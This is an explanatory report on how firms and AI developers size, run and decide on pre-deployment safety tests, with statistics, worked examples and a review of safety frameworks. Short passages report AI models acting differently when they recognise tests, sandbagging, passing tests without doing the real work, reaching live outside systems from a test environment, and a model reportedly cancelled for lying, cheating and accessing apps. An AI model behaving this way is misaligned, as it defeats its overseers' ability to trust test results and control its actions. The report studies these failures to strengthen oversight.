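The scorecard below is for an invented firm with 50 AI systems, four consequential changes a month and capacity for three checks. The triggers are examples of what a firm might choose, not established safety limits.

| Measure | How to obtain it | This quarter | Act if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems missing from the register | Search billing records and access logs | 4 of 50 | Any can move money or alter records |
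| High-stakes changes live but unchecked | Count them in the register | 3 | More than 1 |
| Age of the oldest such change | Use the dates in the register | 70 days | Over 30 days |
| Review workload | Divide new changes by checks the team can finish | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 | Above 0.8 |
| Findings left from the previous version | Count them in the check reports | 3 open, 5 accepted | Any serious finding is open |
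| Planted faults caught | Have testers insert 20 | 11 of 20 | Below 16 |
| Changes with a serious defect within 90 days | Match incidents to changes of the same age | 1 of 12 | 2 or more |
| Changes that staff can explain | Question staff on 5 random changes | 4 of 5 | Any high-stakes change fails |

The workload trigger is below 1 because delays rise steeply as a review team approaches full capacity. With only 12 changes or five interviews in a quarter, one bad result may be chance, so the firm should investigate the case before inferring a trend.

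Combining the rows into a single score would be a mistake because a nearly complete register does not make up for an unchecked agent that can pay out money. A small firm that lacks the resources for planted faults or interviews can begin with the first three rows, which need only the register and a search of its accounts.

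## Deciding how much testing a release needs

A check can finish on time and still include too few tests to reveal a serious failure. A firm can decide how many tests to run by working back from the number of failures it could tolerate in live use.

The refund assistant handles 100,000 requests a month. If the firm can tolerate ten wrong payments in that time, the tolerable failure rate is 10 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. The testers need to know how many requests the assistant must handle correctly before they can rule out a higher rate.

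### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on each request with probability p, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

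The refund firm therefore needs 30,000 tests without a failure. If a system that does a million tasks a day passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million, or one failure every ten days, takes about 30 million tests without a failure.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than showing a lower failure rate. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent, whereas showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

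The bound means that a system with a true rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n. A clean run also cannot show how far below the bound the rate lies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero when testers see no harmful outputs.

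A firm that allows no failures in testing will reject many acceptable systems. An assistant with half the tolerable failure rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the firm ran about 77,500 tests, it could allow up to three failures, and the same assistant would have a 46 per cent chance of passing. The firm has to decide how many failures to allow before testing starts, because adding tests until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95 per cent figure.

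Public safety tests are large enough to catch common failures but far too small to catch rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without failing. A model that fails on average once in 100 requests would pass 0.5 per cent of the time, while one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time.

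Comparing two versions takes more tests than checking one against a limit. By Kaur's figures, 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1 per cent failure rate, testers need about 3,700 tests of each version.

### The limits of testing for rare failures

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is:

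t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time had to grow nearly twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

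Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked the same question about driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, assuming it matched that of human drivers, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Waymo has since covered hundreds of millions of driverless miles, though largely in commercial service rather than in testing before release.

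Computing power has made some of these numbers more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that engineers could now practically simulate very long tests. The doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that marks the results. Requirements had also tightened. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for a reactor two decades earlier.

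The cost of testing AI depends heavily on the task. If a short question cost one cent and an agent task cost $2, 30 million questions would cost $300,000 and 30 million agent tasks would cost $60 million. A consequential change to the system partway through could also mean starting the tests again.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Most requests in a random test are ones the system handles well. Testers can find more failures by searching for them deliberately, but this makes it harder to estimate how often the system will fail in live use. If a red team (people or programs that attack a system to expose its faults) breaks a model in 40 of 100 attempts, that does not mean 40 per cent of live requests would go wrong.

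A technique called importance sampling can recover the underlying failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular answer once in ten attempts and the original would give it once in 50,000, each appearance counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

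On five openly available models, the method matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original, and often enough for testers to see the failures. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm renting a model from a supplier usually lacks.

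The same experiments show why testers should ask each question more than once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but answered 74 per cent at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for the same model, a single run disagreed with the majority result of 20 runs on about 7.5 per cent of prompts. These models are well behind the current frontier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but a single run per prompt is still an unreliable test.

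A failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a model is safe or almost no evidence at all. To tell which, Kaur compares how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one ninth of what they were ((1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1)). Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds by the same amount, if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 requests and an acceptable one half as often.

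If the campaign also breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models, finding nothing cuts the odds that the model has the fault only to two thirds of what they were. A laboratory therefore has to try the campaign on a model that it knows has the fault, and Kaur found that almost no laboratories report the result of such a trial. The whole campaign also counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers base each attempt on the last.

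### Forecasting from the worst results

A test that ends without a failure still shows how close the system came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test request, they measured the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output. They then used the ten highest probabilities to project how the maximum would grow as the number of requests increased.

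The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score tends to decrease linearly with that score. The forecaster fits a line to the ten worst requests and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has at least a 0.01 per cent chance of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent chance. With these invented numbers, every tenfold increase in requests takes the square root of the worst probability:

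| Requests | Chance of harmful output from the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

The test might produce no harmful output, yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 requests would include one that produces harmful output about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The tests covered four Anthropic models, two of them base models without safety training.

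The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same answer in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecast was right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

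The forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tested range and that the test contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a case where these assumptions failed. The study used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

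Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, but it has not been tested at deployment scale. For now, a forecast of serious failures is a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is not enough on its own to approve one.

### Replaying real use

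A firm that already runs an AI system can test a new version by replaying recorded requests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places this step before a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives copies of live requests but its answers never reach users. If the firm chooses the recorded requests at random, the rule of three applies to the period they came from.

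Sorting requests by type makes replay more efficient. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 involves a foreign currency. A random replay of 3,000 requests would contain about three of them. If the firm replays 300 foreign-currency requests separately and finds no failures, it can estimate that their failure rate is below 1 per cent. These requests would then add at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate.

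This assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and that the firm knows how common each type is. Users also change their behavior in response to a system, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. Replay is weakest for conversations and agents. If the new version asks a question that the old one did not, the recording contains no answer, and the testers have to simulate the customer.

### Reusing evidence from an earlier model

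Evidence from earlier systems can reduce the number of new tests needed, but only if the firm can justify its confidence in that evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death. Engineers who are already 90 per cent confident that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers need only 69 million such miles, while those who are 10 per cent confident need 476 million.

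The calculation makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with what the engineers believe. Either the system just meets its design target, a failure rate of ε, or it sits at the tolerable limit, p. If θ is the engineers' confidence that it meets the target, the number of clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence is approximately:

ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95 per cent to 5 per cent. The refund assistant has a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in a million. If we are 90 per cent confident before testing that it meets the target, the number of tests required falls from 30,000 to about 7,500. If we are only 10 per cent confident, the number rises to about 52,000.

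An unbroken record of successful releases is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. Starting from no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. By this formula, it takes eight successes in a row to justify 90 per cent confidence, and ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next release fails to meet its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

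A new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer does not understand, so test results from the predecessor deserve little weight. If the model is the same and only one tool has changed, earlier results deserve more weight, provided testers repeat every test that depends on that tool.

### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes that tests resemble live use and are independent, that the grader catches every failure, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in live use. The table starts from 10,000 tests with no failures, for a system that does a million tasks a day, and breaks one assumption at a time. The numbers are illustrative.

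| Problem | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| The grader misses 40% of failures | 500 |
| The tests are 400 groups of 25 similar prompts | About 1,000 |
| The model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them | 3,000 |
| The tests omit a type of request that makes up 1% of live use | About 10,300 |

The missing request type has the largest effect because the tests don't cover it, so all 10,000 such requests a day could fail. More tests of the same kind would not help. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

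Similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent test. A common correction is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation.

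Repeated answers to one prompt need the same care. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur notes that the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, which matters because users receive individual answers.

If a grader catches only a share s of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). A firm can estimate s by planting known failures among the results, provided they resemble real ones. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, in which 7.8 per cent of the solutions graded correct failed the original developers' tests.

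There is no simple way to correct for a model that recognises tests. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the other 1,000 tests were representative and that the testers knew how many the model had recognised. If the model recognised every test and changed its behaviour, 10,000 clean results would show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Some failures go undetected no matter how many tests are run, because the tests check for the wrong thing. Krentsel and colleagues describe two reasons. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirements and what the people responsible want. A model gap is a difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world ("model" here means the assumptions about the world behind the test, not the AI model). They distinguish both from an evaluation gap, in which the tests miss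 a breach of the written requirements under the assumed conditions. More or better tests can close an evaluation gap.

In the main example, engineers asked an AI system to speed up a data store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test had generated them from a predictable pattern, so the program kept the starting number and recreated each value when asked. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever customers give it (a requirement gap), and the test data followed a pattern that real customers' data do not (a model gap). Running a million more tests from the same generator would not have exposed the problem.

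The refund assistant could have a requirement gap if its rules don't cover large payments. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a firm may not realise it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent has paid its first four-figure one. Before then, such a payment would pass the tests.

A model gap can also affect the test itself. Reviewers examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models reached outside organisations' live systems through a misconfigured test environment. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have missed all three about 80 per cent of the time.

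The firm can narrow a requirement gap by showing borderline cases to the people accountable for the results, and by asking reviewers to find behaviour that obeys the written rules but defeats their purpose. Testers can narrow a model gap by listing their assumptions and deliberately breaking them, for example by making the payment service time out.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can show that either gap has closed for a system in an open, changing world. That seems right, but their framework explains past failures better than it predicts new ones, and it gives no way to estimate the size of a gap. A firm therefore cannot add the gaps to the 3/n bound, so it should list its main assumptions beside the bound.

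### Setting the test effort

No formula can decide how much harm is acceptable, but a firm can make that decision openly and then calculate the tests it implies.

1. List the ways the system could fail, with the harm from each and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Decide how many failures of each kind would be tolerable over a set period. Divide by the expected number of uses to get a rate. For permanent harm, use the system's whole expected life.
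3. Choose a confidence level, with a higher one for permanent harm.
4. Calculate the number of clean tests, then increase it to allow for similar tests and failures that the grader misses.
5. If the firm cannot run that many, reduce what the system can do or how widely people use it, or find another kind of evidence.

For the refund assistant, still at 100,000 requests a month, the first four steps might give these figures before any increase:

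| Failure | Can the firm undo it? | Tolerable number | Confidence | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing reply | Yes | 500 a month | 95% | 600 |
| Wrong payment under $200 | Usually | 10 a month | 95% | 30,000 |
| Bank details sent to a stranger | No | 1 in ten years | 99% | 55 million |

If the grader catches 80 per cent of wrong payments and similarity between the tests halves their value, the firm needs 30,000 × 2 ÷ 0.8, or 75,000, tests instead of 30,000. If use grows tenfold and the firm still tolerates only ten wrong payments a month, it needs ten times as many tests. Releasing to a tenth of customers first reduces the number of tests needed, and the early use provides further evidence.

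The confidence level can depend on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model has an even chance of being unsafe before testing. The tests must then reduce the odds that it is unsafe to 1 to 100. If "unsafe" means one failure in 1,000 and "acceptable" means half that rate, this takes about 9,200 tests without a failure. Fewer tests would be needed if releasing an unsafe model were less bad, or if the model were more likely to be safe before testing.

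Ruling out leaks of bank details would take 55 million tests, which the firm will not run. It would do better to keep the details in a separate system that the assistant cannot read. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that complex software does not have to be almost perfect. They cite British nuclear guidance against assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

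If the assistant does need the details, a separate filter could block most leaks. Suppose tests show that the assistant includes the details in its answer at most once in 10,000 requests, and that the filter misses at most one such answer in 1,000. The details would then leak at most once in 10 million requests, and about 33,000 tests without a failure would support the two separate bounds at 95 per cent confidence. The combined rate holds only if the filter is no more likely to miss the answers that the assistant gets wrong in use than those it was tested on. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program.

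Whatever the firm decides, it should record the number of tests, the number of failures, how similar the tests were and how many planted failures the grader caught. Frontier laboratories rarely publish enough for readers to check their claims in this way. In a preliminary review of nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

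## Running the tests and deciding whether to release

Pre-deployment testing is every test that a developer or buyer runs before a system reaches the people or processes it is meant for. The team sets the scope and pass marks, chooses a version to test, gives testers access and time, records the results and answers objections, and then someone decides whether to release the system. Even a test of the right size can go wrong at any of these steps, especially if the company set the launch date before testing began.

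### Fixing the scope and pass marks

Before the first test, the team writes down which configuration it will test, which failures it will look for and which results would block the release. A team that sets the limit on failures after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that allows the release. For the refund assistant, the plan might allow at most three wrong payments in 77,500 test requests.

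An outsider can detect this by comparing the results with a dated copy of the plan. A developer that wants to keep the plan confidential can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone with the document can later recompute to check that it hasn't changed.

Pass marks can also slip gradually. Suppose a firm requires each version to be about as safe as the last, but its tests are too small to detect a 10 per cent rise in the failure rate. If every version is 10 per cent worse than the one before, the failure rate will be 61 per cent higher after five releases. Testing each version against a fixed maximum failure rate would eventually reveal the increase.

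Some developers reserve the right to change their requirements in response to rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that the company may do so if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This has some logic, because withholding a dangerous ability achieves less once anyone can get it elsewhere. But if several developers have such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

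### How seldom developers promise proof

Following commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the risk-management organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The assessment used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed all of them.

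The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use.

The scores were especially low on the commitments that matter most to a release decision:

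| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that security is enough to prevent theft of the model | 50% (Amazon) | 8 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are enough | 25% (six companies) | None scored higher |
| Evidence that measures against loss of control are enough | 50% (OpenAI) | 11 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Numerical pass marks for misuse safeguards | 10% | None scored higher |
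| Outside verification of misuse safeguards | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | Both made it optional |
| A policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) | 8 of 12 scored 25% or less |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All scored 0% |

A score of 25 per cent means that the document partly addresses the point and gives few details, not that a safeguard works a quarter of the time. As an example of a stronger commitment, Stelling and colleagues give a rule that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) must succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. A developer could clearly fail that test, whereas almost any result is compatible with a promise to reduce risk to "moderate levels", the wording they criticise in Meta's framework.

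The scoring covers only what companies promise in one document, so it may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate one that breaks its promises. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's test results), although its framework promised to share such results. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from earlier work led by one of the scorers. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was scored. The table's main finding still holds, because anyone can check the frameworks for a numerical pass mark.

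OpenAI has since moved towards asking for proof of safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

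### Choosing the checkpoint

Training continues while testers work, so the developer has to choose which checkpoint, a version of the model's weights saved during training, to give them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside organisations have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. Starting early gives testers more time and the developer a better chance of fixing what they find.

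But results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model. Later training can add skills, so a checkpoint's failure at a dangerous task does not show that the released model will fail too. Training meant to remove one fault can also introduce another, or teach the model to hide the original one. The filters and monitors planned for the release may not exist yet, in which case nobody has tested whether they work together.

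Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on an early checkpoint and repeats 300 of them on the final version, with no failures in either run. The first run puts the checkpoint's failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. But only the second run is direct evidence about the model people will use, and it supports a limit of about 1 per cent, ten times higher.

A developer can get most of the benefit of both early and late testing by testing an early checkpoint for dangerous abilities, then freezing the release version and testing that too. The second round should repeat the tests for the most serious harms and every test that an earlier version failed.

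Outsiders can check the system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model, to see which version produced each result. If it gives one set of scores without naming versions, readers cannot tell whether anyone tested the final model. Evaluators' own reports could reveal that the tested version differed from the released one, but contracts may restrict what evaluators can publish. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI published, research results on publicly released versions are no longer confidential, but results on unreleased versions still need the company's written approval. An evaluator would therefore need approval to include the unreleased version's results in a published comparison.

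### How long testers get

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that the shortened tests affected both OpenAI's own safety staff and outside groups, and that testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Earlier, OpenAI had reportedly sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

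OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. City AM reports that the company also cited its testing of "near final" models. In its framework update the same month, OpenAI similarly said that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated evaluations that could keep up. It said experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measured the right things.

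Automation does answer part of the complaint, since a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took weeks. It helps less with problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to discover a particular dangerous ability, and is equally likely to find it on any given day if it has not done so already. The chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60):

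| Length of test | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 95% |

The team would have to search about 26 times as fast to match a six-month test in one week. The 60-day average is an assumption loosely based on the one GPT-4 anecdote, and testers may have spent part of those two months learning how to test an unfamiliar kind of system. Still, the calculation shows how much automation would have to speed up testing for OpenAI's reply to hold.

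Published figures for later releases are sparse, and they measure different things:

| Release | Who was testing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testers in general | Up to six months |
| o3 (2025) | Internal and outside testers | Reportedly under a week |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Outside reviewers of OpenAI's methods | Several weeks |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Outside evaluators | OpenAI's account of the tests gives no duration |
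| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI, on cyberattack abilities | At most 25 days for the additional tests |

The last figure comes from two dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says that further evaluations had confirmed this. Other tests of Astra may have begun much earlier.

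These figures cannot show whether test times are still shrinking, although outside testers told Axios in 2026 that they too were getting days instead of weeks. Developers could settle this by stating in each system card when each group of testers gained access, when it finished, how many people took part and which version they tested. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a card that lists many impressive organisations but gives no dates.

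### Who does the testing

More time helps testers little if they cannot see enough of the system. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are public or ready for production, but it may give them more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, groups working on cybersecurity and biological risks tested versions with and without safety measures, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This helps expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

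OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, but a tester that relies on repeat business may still hesitate to deliver bad news. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. These are reasonable purposes, but the right to approve publications also lets the company delay or block criticism. A promise not to interfere with outside findings, which Stelling and colleagues looked for, would be more useful here than another assurance of independence.

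Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the pilot assessors. Working in a secure on-site environment, they are to examine the models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

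Embedding evaluators in the laboratory should make short deadlines easier to meet, because they can learn the system between releases. They may also come to see problems as the laboratory does. Cooling-off periods can limit the influence of a possible future job there, but evaluators would still rely on the laboratory for access.

Government testers do not depend on fees from the developer, and they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a private group would struggle to obtain. But a government may want its national companies to succeed, and under voluntary agreements it tests only what companies choose to share. OpenAI works with the British and American government institutes. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for stronger public institutions to carry out pre-deployment evaluations.

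| | Internal testers | Paid outside testers | Embedded evaluators | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the widest | Production-ready models, with more for some tests | On-site, up to employee level under the 2026 pledges | By agreement, where testing is voluntary |
| Independence | Their employer profits from the release | The developer pays most and may approve publications | Conflict rules apply, but the developer controls access | No need for fees, but possible political interests |
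| Time | Can start during training | From days to several weeks | Can continue between releases | Depends on the agreement |
| Power over the release | Advise, unless the company gives them a veto | Warn | Warn and raise disputes | Warn, where testing is voluntary |

The bottom row shows a weakness that better access would not fix. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a live system, rather than only advise halting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but lack this power. They propose that laboratories eventually sign contracts giving it to an outside supervisor, and that legislation later make this permanent.

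### Recording results and answering objections

The record should include every test in the plan, along with abandoned runs and the reasons for abandoning them. Otherwise a team can run an evaluation five times and report only the best result. An outsider can compare the number of reported tests with the plan, and an auditor can check both against the computing logs.

Testers then need a chance to object before the decision. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is a useful precedent. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outside groups had the computing power or expertise to do the retraining, so OpenAI's staff did it themselves and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results.

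Over several weeks, the assessors examined the evidence and made structured recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could judge its responses. They still had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiments as it described.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would require this kind of written reply for every consequential decision. The objection should come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval, and the record should show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. If staff add the objection after the decision, the record is not evidence that it could have changed the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the full record to a supervisor and publish a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff can speak freely.

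Outsiders can then count how many decisions changed after an objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this more informative than the number of releases stopped, because a good objection often leads to a fix before anyone needs to stop the release. If a company reports hundreds of objections and no changed decisions, either its plans were exceptionally good or it is ignoring the objections.

### The release decision

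A committee can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a release needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who make the decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Publishing the advisory group's recommendation with the final decision would at least show when the two differed.

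Rosenbacke and colleagues want one named person to own each decision, even if many people contribute to it. Their record covers who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone can still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. For an organisation that buys its AI, a page is enough. An invented record for the refund assistant might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Refund assistant 4.2, with both payment tools |
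| Pass mark | At most 3 wrong payments in 77,500 tests, fixed on 1 March |
| Evidence | 2 wrong payments; test team finished on 28 March |
| Objection | 29 March: the tests omitted foreign-currency refunds |
| Reply | Accepted; staff will handle those refunds until tests finish |
| Decision | Release on 30 March; J. Marsh, head of operations |
| How to undo it | Return to version 4.1; the team tried this on 25 March |
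| Outcome | Review on 30 June |

The objection changed the release but didn't stop it, and the dates show that it was raised before the release. If the assistant later pays a foreign-currency refund on its own, the firm will know that the payment broke a condition of the release.

### A release that OpenAI held back

Safety tests can stop a commercially important launch, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says that it was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to do more complex tasks with less human help.

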